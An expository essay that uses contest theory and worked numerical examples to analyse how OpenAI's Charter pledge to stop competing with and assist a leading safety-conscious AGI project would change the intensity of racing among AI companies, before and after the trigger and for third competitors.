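# Pledges to stop and assist a leading rival: what contest theory says about their effect on racing

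## The pledge and the models of racing used to study it

A stop-and-assist pledge is a one-sided public promise to stop competing with a rival, and start helping it, if that rival gets close to the goal first. The usual motive is a worry that racing can push everyone to skip sensible precautions. A competitor who cares how the technology turns out may prefer losing a careful race to winning a careless one. The best-known example is in the Charter of OpenAI, the American AI company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI published this one-page statement of principles in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. On 18 April, its strategy director, Jack Clark, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Charter was "a document we recently published" (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

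Economists use contest theory to study situations in which competitors spend resources to win a prize that only one of them can have. It offers a way to work out how such a pledge affects a race.

### What OpenAI promised

The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company feared that the last phase of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI "before we do", OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It added that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

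The pledge covers only "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" projects, but OpenAI defined neither term and named nobody to judge whether a project qualifies. The pledge would not oblige OpenAI to stop competing with or assist a project it considered reckless, even if that project were months away from AGI.

The words "before we do" add a comparison with OpenAI. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance. (Both can exceed one half because they are chances of succeeding, not of being first.) The rival meets the example condition, but OpenAI is ahead, so on the natural reading it has no obligation. If the numbers were swapped, OpenAI would have to stop while its own prospects were still good. Either way, the trigger is a forecast about two organisations, and nobody can observe that it has been met as they could observe a missed payment. OpenAI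 also offered the two-year figure only as an example of a possible trigger.

OpenAI could stop competing without a rival's consent, but it could assist only a rival that accepted the help, and a leading project might not want a former competitor inside its laboratories. It is also unclear what the help would consist of. Testing the leader's system for dangerous behaviour is quite different from speeding up its training. In a later statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which is narrower than the Charter's wording.

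OpenAI left the rest to "case-by-case agreements". These would have to settle whether "stop competing" covers the sale of existing products or only research towards AGI, how quickly OpenAI must stop, what it gets in return, and whether it may start again if the leader stalls.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", so it claimed to place some value on a rival's success. It stated that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The pledge therefore does not commit OpenAI to going slowly before the trigger is met. The pledge is still in the Charter, but OpenAI's chief executive did not repeat it when he restated the company's aims in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026).

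### Promises that resemble it

Some press accounts misleadingly call the clause "merge and assist", but OpenAI did not mention a merger. In a merger, two firms that roughly know their relative positions bargain over a price, and both sign. OpenAI made its pledge alone, without naming a price, years before anyone could know who would lead. A case-by-case agreement might result in something close to a merger, but the pledge does not require one.

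The pledge also differs from an offer to stop if rivals stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both spoke in favour of a pause on condition that every competitor paused too. A company that makes such an offer can keep racing until all its competitors pause, whereas a stop-and-assist pledge requires it to stop while its rival continues, and then to help that rival.

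### Effort, prize and stake

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón builds a contest from the contenders, the efforts they choose before anyone receives the prize, the cost of those efforts, the prize, and a contest success function, which is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning.

Effort is whatever a competitor spends to raise its chance of winning, such as money for chips and salaries at an AI company. Neither the winner nor the loser gets it back. In a research contest, spending also determines the expected date of the invention, as Baik points out in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*, so a theory about spending can have implications for speed.

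A competitor's stake is the difference between what it gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. Call these amounts W and L, the chance of winning p and the effort x. The expected payoff is then

p·W + (1 − p)·L − x = L + p·(W − L) − x

The competitor receives at least L whatever happens, so only the stake, W − L, affects how hard it should try. In most textbook contests the loser gets nothing, so the stake equals the prize. A pledger, however, may benefit even if its rival wins. Let α, the value of the rival's win, be the fraction of the prize's worth that the pledger still enjoys in that case, from 0 to 1. If the prize is worth 100 and α is 0.4, the pledger gets 100 by winning and 40 by losing, so its stake is 60. If α were 1, it would have no selfish reason to race. OpenAI's remark about aiding others amounts to a claim that its α was above zero.

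### The Tullock contest

The simplest contest success function, and the one that economists use most for problems of this sort, comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort:

p1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

The contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket. The side that makes more effort is more likely to win but can still lose, and if neither makes any, each has an even chance. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) lists research races among the standard applications, and Corchón cites work that derives formulas of this family from models of patent races and innovation tournaments, so there are reasons to use the formula beyond convenience. Recent work on AI uses related formulas. Fudenberg and Koh divide profits between two firms this way in their leading example, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and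 the Speed of Frontier AI*, allocates a commercial prize among AI companies with a similar formula applied to their arrival dates.

Take two competitors with stakes v1 and v2. Each unit of effort costs one unit of money, both know both stakes, and they choose at the same time. Competitor 1 picks x1 to make v1·x1/(x1 + x2) − x1 as large as possible. It should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected winnings, and the same holds for competitor 2:

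v1·x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1  
v2·x1 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x1/x2 = v1/v2, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting that back into either equation gives total effort of v1·v2/(v1 + v2), and then

x1 = v1²·v2 / (v1 + v2)²  
x2 = v1·v2² / (v1 + v2)²

These efforts form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. Competitor 1 wins with probability v1/(v1 + v2), and its expected gain after subtracting its effort is v1³/(v1 + v2)².

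When both stakes are 100, each side spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25, compared with 50 if a free coin toss decided the winner. The table compares this case with two others. Competitor 1 is the pledger and competitor 2 is the rival.

| Pledger's stake | Rival's stake | Pledger's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Pledger's chance |
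|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 100 | 14.1 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 150 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% |

When the pledger's stake falls to 60, the rival also reduces its effort a little. When the rival's stake rises to 150, the rival puts in much more effort and the pledger slightly less. The favourite is the competitor more likely to win when both choose their efforts optimally, and the other is the underdog. Nti proves in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* that, in general, a larger stake for the underdog raises both efforts, while a larger stake for the favourite raises the favourite's effort and lowers the underdog's.

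The reason is that a competitor's best effort rises with its opponent's effort until that effort reaches a quarter of the competitor's own stake, and then falls. For a competitor with a stake of 100, the best response to an effort of 9 is 21, to 25 is 25, to 49 is 21 again, and to 100 is zero. A favourite is in the rising range, so it slackens when its opponent does, while an underdog is in the falling range and presses harder. Whether one competitor's restraint calms or encourages another therefore depends on who is ahead and by how much.

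Being better at the race has a different effect from wanting the prize more. Suppose both stakes are 100 but each unit of one side's effort counts double. Each side then puts in 22.2 units of effort, less than in the even contest, and the more able side wins two times in three. Baik shows that, starting from an even contest, any advantage in ability lowers both sides' effort. A less able competitor can still be the favourite if it wants the prize enough.

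Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit to its effort first spends more than it would if both sides chose at once, while an underdog who can do so spends less. With stakes of 100 for the favourite and 60 for the underdog, the favourite would spend 41.7 instead of 23.4 if it moved first, and the underdog would cut its effort from 14.1 to 8.3. If the underdog moved first, it would spend only 9, and the favourite would spend 21. A stop-and-assist pledge is an unusual commitment because it sets no current level of effort, only a later stop that may never happen.

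### All-pay auctions and races in stages

In an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins, and everyone pays for their effort. No fixed pair of efforts can be an equilibrium. If one side planned to spend 30, the other would spend 31, and the bidding would rise until one side preferred to drop out, but then the other would want to spend almost nothing. The competitors therefore have to choose their efforts at random. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) sets out the solution, which goes back to earlier work by Hillman and Riley. With both stakes at 100, each side picks an effort at random between 0 and 100. Together they spend 100 on average, which is the whole prize, so neither has an expected gain. If one stake falls to 60, the underdog stays out 40% of the time, average total effort drops to 48, and the favourite wins 70% of the time, with an expected gain of 40. The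 disadvantage reduces total effort more here than in the Tullock contest, where luck plays a part and the same change lowers total effort only from 50 to 37.5.

A race in stages can be modelled as a series of small contests, in which the first competitor to win a set number takes the prize. Unlike a single contest, this model lets a competitor be "close to the goal". A competitor's stake in each stage is the difference between its prospects after winning that stage and its prospects after losing it. Suppose the prize is 100, the leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. If each stage is an all-pay auction, the laggard gives up at once, because winning the stage would only bring it level, and a level all-pay auction is worth nothing to either side. If each stage is a Tullock contest, being level is worth 25, so the laggard has a stake of 25 and the leader has a stake of 75. The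 laggard spends 4.7 against the leader's 14.1 and wins the stage one time in four. Konrad and Kovenock show that small prizes for winning single stages also keep laggards in the race. With a prize of 10 per stage, the laggard in the all-pay version keeps competing and wins the next stage about one time in 22. An AI company that can sell each new generation of its models has similar stage prizes, so it may well keep competing long after its chance of finishing first has become poor.

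### What decides whether a pledge works

Much depends on how rivals respond before the pledge is triggered. The pledge makes a lead more valuable to them, since a rival that gets far enough ahead loses a competitor and gains its help, and a larger prize usually leads to more effort. Having fewer competitors or less total spending would not necessarily reduce the danger either, because OpenAI's stated worry was about time for precautions, and neither change automatically leaves more of it. The pledger also has to keep its promise while it still has its staff, chips and investors, and some chance of catching up. And somebody has to decide that a rival has passed even odds of success, using evidence that the rival may want to exaggerate and the pledger may want to doubt.

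## How a pledge that is sure to be kept changes the race before and after the trigger

Suppose that the pledger, A, cannot go back on its promise, and that its rival, B, knows this. The pledge can then change B's behaviour long before the trigger. B learns from it that A minds losing less than an ordinary competitor would and, more importantly, that B will be rewarded for getting ahead.

### A pledger with less to lose

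In most contest models, a competitor cares only about whether it wins. *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster, 1993) instead gives each competitor a value for each possible winner, so that it can prefer one rival's victory to another's. With two competitors, A values its own victory at the full worth of the prize and B's victory at α times that. Tullock's original contest is the special case in which α is zero. Linster's model also covers contests over public goods, which people other than the winner can enjoy.

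Rearranging the equilibrium conditions of the Tullock contest gives two rules that make the rest of the arithmetic easy:

effort = stake × chance of winning × chance of losing  
expected gain = stake × (chance of winning)²

A competitor's expected gain is its expected payoff, net of effort, minus its payoff from losing. Both rules still hold if one side's effort counts double.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side. If α is 0, both spend 25 and each has an even chance of winning. If α is 0.5, A's stake is only 50, so A spends 11.1 and wins one time in three. B's effort falls from 25 to 100 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 22.2, because B can ease off against a weaker opponent.

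Now suppose the prize is worth 200 to A and 100 to B. With α at 0, A spends 44.4 against B's 22.2 and wins two times in three. With α at 0.5, A's stake drops to 100 and the contest becomes even, so B's effort rises from 22.2 to 25. Halving A's stake therefore raises B's effort if A was well ahead, but lowers it if the two started level.

B's effort changes little in either example, staying between 22.2 and 25 while its chance of winning ranges from one third to two thirds. It would fall substantially only if A were nearly indifferent to who wins. If the prize were worth 100 to both and α were 0.9, for example, B's effort would be 8.3. B's chance of winning changes more noticeably, rising by about 17 percentage points in both examples. Total effort falls in both, from 50 to 33.3 and from 66.7 to 50, mostly because A's effort falls.

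Whether A wants B to know that its stake is small also depends on who is ahead. In a comment on Dixit's article about commitment, Baik and Shogren (1992) concluded that the underdog would go first if the competitors could choose the order. With stakes of 100 for the favourite and 60 for the underdog, the favourite expects to gain 39.1 if both choose at once, 41.7 if it goes first, and 49 if the underdog goes first. The underdog expects 8.4, 1.7 and 9 in the same three cases. Both sides are best off when the underdog makes a small effort first and the favourite responds with a moderate one, so only the underdog has a selfish reason to advertise restraint.

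A stop-and-assist pledge doesn't fix A's present effort, but publishing a small stake has an effect similar to fixing it. If A's stake is 50 and B mistakenly thinks it is 100, B spends 25 and A can gain at most 4.3, whereas if B knows the truth, B spends 22.2 and A gains 5.6. If A is the favourite, it is better off when B overestimates its stake. But a competitor who is level with B would also gain by pretending to care less than it does, so B has some reason to discount a remark like OpenAI's about aiding others.

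### The trigger as a prize

The pledge's second effect doesn't depend on A's feelings about B, so α is zero again here. The prize is worth 100 to each side. The race has an early stage and a late stage, each a Tullock contest. The early winner's effort counts double in the late stage, and whoever wins the late stage takes the prize. If A has made a pledge, B triggers it by winning the early stage.

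In the late stage without a pledge, the stakes are equal, so both sides spend the same amount, and the leader wins two times in three because its effort counts double. Each spends 100 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 22.2. The leader's expected gain is 100 × (2/3)² = 44.4 and the laggard's is 100 × (1/3)² = 11.1.

In the early stage, both compete for the difference between leading and trailing, which is 44.4 − 11.1 = 33.3. The early contest is even, so each spends 33.3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8.3. Two early efforts of 8.3 and two late efforts of 22.2 total 61.1.

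Now suppose that only A pledges. If B wins the early stage, A stops. B takes the prize without having to fight for it, and A gets nothing. If A wins the early stage, the race goes on as before. The early stakes are therefore

A: 44.4 − 0 = 44.4  
B: 100 − 11.1 = 88.9

B has twice as much to gain as A from winning the early stage, so it wins that stage two times in three. A spends 44.4 × 2/9 = 9.9 on it and B spends 88.9 × 2/9 = 19.8. The late contest takes place only if A wins the early one, which happens a third of the time, so expected late effort falls from 44.4 to 14.8. Total effort across both stages is 44.4. A must now win both stages to win the prize, so its chance is 1/3 × 2/3, or 22%.

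If both sides pledge, whoever loses the early stage stops. The early stage is then a simple contest for a prize of 100. Each side spends 25 on it and nothing later.

| Who pledges | A's early effort | B's early effort | Expected late effort, both | Total effort | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.3 | 8.3 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 50% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
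| Only A | 9.9 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 44.4 | 22% | 4.9 | 50.6 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

A's pledge more than doubles B's early effort. It also slightly raises A's own early effort, because if A falls behind, it loses the 11.1 it could otherwise have expected as a laggard. The pledge reduces total effort, but all of the reduction comes after the trigger, and the race before the trigger is harder. This shift helps if the dangerous decisions, where haste does its damage, come at the very end, but it does harm if the industry forms its habits in the early years.

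The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Two competitors who both pledge expect 25 each, compared with 19.4 if neither pledges. But B does better by not pledging, whether A has pledged (50.6 against 25) or not (19.4 against 4.9). A pledge by A alone therefore gives B no selfish reason to pledge in return, so the two would have to agree to pledge together.

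A competitor with α at zero would never make this pledge for its own benefit, since the pledge lowers A's expected payoff by 14.5. The loss is much smaller for a pledger that values the rival's win. If A's α is 0.5, the pledge lowers A's expected payoff by only 2.2, from 52.5 to 50.3, even though A's chance of winning falls from 26% to 7%. B's early effort still rises, from 6.5 to 9.2, while total effort drops from 35.1 to 16.1.

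### What B would pay to qualify

OpenAI's pledge covers only some projects, so B has to qualify for it. In the worked example B expects 50.6 if the pledge applies to it and 19.4 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 31.2 to qualify, nearly a third of the value of the prize. The figure hardly changes (30.9) if A has an α of 0.5. A safety condition could therefore lead B to take substantial precautions, provided that B pays for them before the race starts and that A can check them.

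B would sacrifice even more at the moment of the trigger. Once it has won the early stage, it expects 44.4 if A carries on and 100 if A stops, so it would sacrifice up to 55.6 on precautions to make A stop. Requiring the precautions at that point also makes the lead less valuable to B, so B puts less effort into winning it. If the precautions take 30 from B at the trigger, its early effort is 14.4 instead of 19.8. If they take nearly 55.6, its early effort is about 8.2, roughly what it would be without a pledge. A strict condition therefore both secures precautions and reduces early effort, while a lax one does neither. However, some precautions may be impossible to add late, such as those that affect how a company designs and trains a system.

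The pledge gives B less reason to take precautions when claims about them are hard to check. Suppose that B can either take real precautions or falsely claim to have taken them, that an inspector catches half of false claims before the race starts, and that a competitor whose claim fails loses only the benefit of the pledge. Lying then gives B, on average, half of the 31.2 without any precautions, so B will take real ones only if they cost less than 15.6. Vague standards have a similar effect. If B expects even real precautions to satisfy A only half the time, it will again spend no more than 15.6 on them. OpenAI left its own conditions undefined, so a rival could not have worked out which precautions would meet them.

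These calculations also assume that A and B are the only competitors. If a third competitor had made no pledge, B would still have to beat it after A stopped, so A's exit would be worth less to B.

### Moving the trigger

The two-stage example has only one place to put the trigger, so comparing trigger positions requires a longer race. In the race used here, the first side to win three stages takes the prize of 100, and each stage is a Tullock contest in which both sides' efforts count equally. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, shows how to solve such races by working backwards from the positions nearest the finish, using the value of each position to find the stakes in the stage before it. The figures below were calculated with the same method, again with α at zero and a pledge by A alone.

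| When A stops | A's effort in the first stage | B's effort in the first stage | Total effort in the whole race | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.5 | 17.5 | 63.8 | 50% |
| When B is ahead and needs one more win | 12.8 | 19.1 | 59.6 | 35% |
| As soon as B is ahead | 12.3 | 22.2 | 49.9 | 29% |

An earlier trigger saves more effort in total, but it lowers A's chance of winning by more and gives B a stronger reason to hurry at the start. A later trigger changes the start of the race less, and B puts in the most effort just before A would have to stop. If each side has one win and needs two more, the pledge raises B's effort from 16.4 to 23.7, because one more win for B would now remove its opponent.

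Critics of OpenAI's clause often grant that stopping at the last minute is better than never stopping, but complain that it leaves the earlier race intact, and that this race uses up the years in which people might have learnt how to make the technology safe. In the models, however, a pledge with a late trigger changes the earlier race. B speeds up in every version above, while the two sides' total early effort can fall or rise. In the three-win race, combined first-stage effort falls from 34.9 without a pledge to 31.9 with the later trigger, because A cuts its effort by more than B raises its own. In the two-stage example, combined early effort rises from 16.7 to 29.6.

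Some of these critics want OpenAI to stop when it would otherwise begin to race. OpenAI can presumably judge its own intentions better than a rival's chances of success, so this trigger would be easier to recognise. It would also come earlier, and rivals who knew about it would try to be ahead by then.

A different kind of model, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives some support to stopping early. Two firms each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology, and further development risks disaster. After one firm stops, the other goes on at least as far as a monopolist would. It may go further if the first firm's technology was already advanced, because a more advanced competitor makes it more profitable for the remaining firm to improve its own product. In this model, a pledger that stops sooner gives its rival less reason to continue. However, these firms sell what they build rather than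 race for a single prize, so a lead doesn't earn the reward that counts against an early trigger in the staged contest.

### Spending and speed

In the worked example, once A has stopped, B spends nothing in the late stage on trying to beat A. B still has to build the technology, and the Tullock contest leaves out the cost and time that takes.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a race in which two firms must each complete two stages of research, and the first to finish takes the prize. At every moment, each firm sees how far the other has got and chooses a speed, meaning its chance per unit of time of completing its current stage. Each increase in speed costs more than the last. The leader always goes faster than the follower, and if the follower catches up, both speed up.

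Grossman and Shapiro also consider a policy that closely resembles a pledge by both sides. The government awards a patent to the first firm that completes stage one, and the other firm has to leave the race. In their simulations, this rule usually raises the firms' total earnings after stage one, because they no longer spend money competing to finish. The exceptions occur when time is very valuable or speed is very expensive, so that closing a laboratory is wasteful. But the rule can also intensify competition in stage one, and in some settings this cancels the whole benefit. The firms would then favor the rule once one of them was ahead, though they would have opposed it at the outset.

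The same model can include a one-sided pledge. Suppose the prize is 100, the future is not discounted, and each unit of time costs a laboratory 25 plus the square of its speed. Without a pledge, both firms start at a speed of 18.3. A firm that gets ahead then moves at 19.6 while the other follows at 12.8. If A promises to stop once B completes stage one, A starts at 21.8 and B at 26.2, and the first breakthrough comes about a quarter sooner. If B makes that breakthrough, A stops and B slows to 5, the speed at which progress costs least. The last stage then takes B more than five times as long as the race would otherwise have taken to finish from that point. This is close to what OpenAI said it wanted, which was time at the end, but the pledge again makes the race start faster.

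The long pause depends on B's patience, though. A lone researcher who isn't in a hurry can work at the lowest-cost pace, but Grossman and Shapiro point out that discounting gives even a firm without rivals a reason to speed up as it nears the goal. If the discount rate is high enough that waiting for the length of a contested race takes about a quarter off the value of the prize, A's stopping reduces B's speed in the last stage only modestly, from 23.9 to 18.5.

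The kind of assistance A gives after stopping also matters. Grossman and Shapiro mention in passing that a leader would do well to acquire the follower's laboratory, since it could then set the pace of both. Suppose A hands over its laboratory to B. With the same discount rate, B runs the two laboratories at a combined speed of 28.5, which is faster than it would have gone with A still racing close behind. Help with research can thus undo the slowdown caused by A's exit. Testing B's system for faults wouldn't have this effect, so much of the result would have depended on the "case-by-case agreements" that OpenAI left for later.

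### When the laggard would give up anyway

A's promise to stop does little for B if A would have stopped anyway. Several models of races predict that a competitor will stop once it falls far enough behind, but they differ on how far that is.

Any lead, however small, can be enough to keep a rival out of a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms in a race that would lose money for both if both stayed to the end. Each firm's chance of a discovery grows with its experience, and neither can gain experience faster than the other, so the firm that started first always has more. It will therefore be the first to reach the point at which staying is worthwhile whatever happens. The rival foresees this and never enters, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first. A follower will stay in the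 race only if it has some prospect of becoming the favourite.

The outcome changes if the follower can jump ahead. In another of their models, each firm learns of its rival's latest move only after a delay. A firm can go slow, advancing one step at low cost, or go fast, advancing two steps at more than double the cost. If the firms are level near the finish, both go fast. If one is two steps behind, it drops out and the leader goes slow. If the gap is one step, both firms randomize so that their rival can't predict their move. Suppose the prize is 100, a slow move costs 5, a fast one costs 12, and the leader has one step left. The follower then gives up 86% of the time and otherwise goes fast, while the leader goes fast 76% of the time to avoid being overtaken. As the delay gets shorter, the lead needed to drive out a follower shrinks towards zero.

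Cost, like distance, can make a follower quit. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a follower is most likely to quit if running a laboratory is expensive, the prize is small, or the future counts for little. In the numerical version above, the follower stays in when a laboratory costs 25 per unit of time and quits when it costs 225. At 225, A's pledge would change nothing, because B would already expect A to quit if it fell behind. Both would already be racing for the first breakthrough as though it were the whole prize. Likewise, in the two-stage contest, if the loser of the early stage always quit, each side would spend 25 early and nothing late, as when both pledge.

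Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a related conclusion for races without luck. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and if competition affects it at all, it does so only in the first stage. When they added luck, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the follower kept going. The leader still made the greater effort, and both tried harder as the gap closed. Taken at face value, this makes it hard to design a pledge that is both cheap and useful. If A stops only when it is far behind, it gives up little, but there is little effort left to save. If it stops when it is just behind, it ends the race at its most intense, and gives up a real chance of winning. (The laboratory test *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* gave the theory only limited support, and leaders didn't invest more than followers who were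 fairly close.)

The same trade-off appears when the value of a lead changes. In the two-stage example, a leader wins 67% of the time without a pledge, and A's promise raises B's early effort by 11.4. If the prize instead goes to the first side to win two equal Tullock stages, a one-win lead gives an 88% chance of winning, and the promise raises B's first-stage effort by 7.3. If those stages are all-pay auctions, the side that falls behind gives up at once, so the promise adds nothing.

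Konrad and Kovenock find that, in all-pay auctions, the small stage prizes that keep a laggard in the race also make spending fall and then partly recover as the gap widens. With a final prize of 100 and 10 for each stage, two level competitors together spend 110 on average in the next stage. If one is a single win behind, they spend only 5.5 in total. If the gap is two or more wins, they spend 10 and the laggard wins the stage half the time. Neither side then expects the next stage to decide the final prize, so they compete for the 10 on equal terms. Heavy spending by an AI company that is far behind may therefore be poor evidence that it expects to build AGI first.

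A pledge has little effect on the competition for the final prize in such a race. Suppose the first to win two stages takes the final prize of 100, and A promises to stop if B wins the first stage. Without the promise, A would compete in the second stage mostly for that stage's prize of 10, so the promise only lets B take that 10 uncontested. B's chance of winning the first stage rises only from 50% to 54%. If "stop competing" covers selling existing products, the pledge requires A to give up the 10 as well as the final prize.

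## What assistance to the leader does to the competitors who remain

A real race to AGI has more than two entrants, so it doesn't end when the pledger stops. Let C be a third competitor that A doesn't intend to help, perhaps because A considers it careless about safety. C has more reason to race because A has stopped, but less because A's help has made B stronger.

### Stopping without assisting

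In a Tullock contest for a prize of V, each of n equal entrants spends (n − 1)V/n² and expects to gain V/n², as Kräkel and Sliwka (2002) show in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*. If the prize is 100 and there are three entrants, A, B and C, each spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7, and expects to gain 11.1. When A stops, total effort falls to 50, but B and C each raise theirs from 22.2 to 25, and each one's expected gain more than doubles, to 25. C benefits as much as B because its chance of winning also rises from a third to a half.

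The effect is stronger if B is already ahead. Suppose B's effort counts twice as much as A's or C's. When A leaves the three-way race, C's effort rises from 16 to 22.2, and C's chance of winning rises from 20% to 33%. One exit matters much less in a crowded race. If one of ten equal entrants leaves, total effort falls only from 90 to 88.9.

An exit can also draw in a newcomer. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for entrants with unequal stakes, which implies that a competitor takes part only if its stake exceeds the combined effort of the others. While A, B and C together spend 66.7, a fourth company with a stake of 60 stays out. Once A has stopped, B and C together spend only 50, so the fourth company enters and wins about one time in 11.

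OpenAI promised to stop competing with the project that qualifies for its help, and did not mention its other rivals. But if there is only one prize, anything OpenAI does to beat those rivals also works against the project it promised to help.

### How much help discourages the outsider

Now suppose that A stops and also helps B, so that each unit of B's effort counts b times. B's chance of winning becomes b·xB/(b·xB + xC). If the prize is worth V to both, the equilibrium conditions become

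V·b·xC / (b·xB + xC)² = 1  
V·b·xB / (b·xB + xC)² = 1

Both equations can hold only if the two efforts are equal. Writing x for both gives

x = bV / (1 + b)²

B wins with probability b/(1 + b). In the table, effective effort counts each unit of B's effort b times.

| How much B's effort counts (b) | Effort of each side | C's chance | B's effective effort | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
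| 1 (no help) | 25 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 40% | 36 | 60 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33% | 44.4 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 25% | 56.25 | 75 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 17% | 69.4 | 83.3 |

Any help from A makes C try less hard than it would if A stopped without helping. But C tries less hard than in the original three-way race only if b is above 2. At exactly 2, C makes the same effort as before, wins as often and expects the same gain, as though it still faced A and B separately. With weaker help, C tries harder than it did before A stopped. If B's effort already counted double before the trigger, A's help would have to make it count four times for C's position to be the same as in the original race.

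In a race that began with four equal entrants, b = 1.5 would be enough, and with n entrants the threshold is (n − 1)/(n − 2).

The last column shows that C's effort falls below its original 22.2 only when total effective effort rises above its original 66.7. This is a drawback if effective effort means research progress, because A can then reduce C's effort below its original level only by making the whole race faster than it was when A was competing.

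Weaker contestants might not react as the formula predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes a variant in which they try harder as the gap widens, up to a point, but the paper's data do not support this.

### Helping without stopping

In *Bargaining over R&D Technology in Open Innovation*, Lee and Jindapon (2024) study a company that shares a better research method with some of its competitors and then keeps competing. Suppose A has a method that makes effort count double, and B and C start without it. A can choose among four policies.

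| What A does | C's chance | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method and races | 20% | 80 |
| Gives B the method and races | 0% | 100 |
| Gives B the method and stops | 33% | 66.7 |
| Keeps the method and stops | 50% | 50 |

C quits if it faces two competitors whose methods are at least twice as good as its own. If A then stops, C comes back, because in a Tullock contest at least two competitors always make some effort. *Endogenous network formation in patent contests* (Marinucci and Vergote, 2009) finds a similar effect in an all-pay auction where firms have private valuations of a patent. Cooperation between some firms can make the others drop out, even though all started equal.

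So if A's main worry is that C might win, A does better by sharing its method and staying in the race, which the pledge forbids. But this produces the fastest race of the four, with A and B still competing against each other.

### Who gains when two competitors join forces

When A stops in favour of B, the contest changes much as it would if two firms merged and closed one of them. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) works out when such cooperation is profitable. The answer depends partly on the number of entrants, as Kräkel and Sliwka's formula shows.

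With three equal entrants, a merger of two is profitable because it raises their combined expected gain from 22.2 to 25. The outsider's expected gain rises from 11.1 to 25, an increase five times as large, and it pays nothing for this. With four entrants, a merger of two lowers their combined gain from 12.5 to 11.1, while each of the two outsiders goes from 6.25 to 11.1. The merger is profitable only if a third firm joins. Kräkel and Sliwka also let all the owners bid for one another's firms at the same time. With five or more firms, none merge, because each owner would rather stay independent and benefit from the weaker competition after others merge.

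In a three-way race, B could compensate A for stopping under the pledge, since B gains 13.9 and A gives up 11.1. In a four-way race it could not, since B gains 4.9 and A gives up 6.25. But if A's help makes B's effort count just 5% more, B's gain covers A's loss in the four-way race too. The outsiders still benefit unless the help makes B's effort count more than one and a half times as much.

Huck and colleagues also ask whether cooperating firms should keep all their products in the contest, and find that the answer depends on how the chance of winning responds to effort. Suppose that a project's weight in the contest is the square root of what its owner spends on it. Spending 100 on one project gives a weight of 10, while spending 50 on each of two gives a combined weight of 14.1. In such a race, closing A's laboratory gives up a useful second attempt, although in a plain Tullock contest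 closing it makes no difference.

### Sharing the work and the prize

A and B might instead stay separate and form an alliance. In a survey of the theory, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, Bloch (2010) reports that two competitors out of three have no incentive to ally against the third unless working together makes them more effective. Each ally gets only part of the prize and is tempted to let the other do the work.

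Suppose A and B pool their efforts against C and agree to split the prize evenly. Together they spend 11.1, down from 44.4 when they raced separately. C spends 22.2 and wins two times in three. Each ally's expected gain stays at 11.1, while C's rises from 11.1 to 44.4. If the allies instead have to compete with each other for the prize after winning it, in a second Tullock contest, they spend 4 between them against C. C then wins 80% of the time, and each ally's expected gain is only 3.

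*Brothers in Arms*, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, found far less free-riding among allies in experiments than theory predicts. But the former allies then fought over the spoils even harder than strangers did. *Once the conflict is over* (2012), a Max Planck Society summary of the study, reports this result and recommends agreeing on the division in advance. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that players committed to above-average effort preferred to stand alone. When the experimenters forced them into an alliance, they spent even more and their partners spent less. A leading AI company may well be this sort of player and turn down the help.

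A pledger that asks for nothing avoids most of these problems, since B keeps the whole prize and has no partner whose effort it can rely on. A pledger that wants a share of the prize reintroduces them. If A is to receive 20% of the prize when B wins, A's help must make B's effort count 1.25 times as much just to restore B's even chance against C. A fixed payment in advance doesn't have this effect. Lee and Jindapon likewise find that fixed fees leave effort unchanged, while fees that depend on winning make the licensees try less hard and can keep outsiders in the race.

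### Staff, computing power, research results and safety work

Competition law may rule out some kinds of help, but they also differ in what they do to B's speed.

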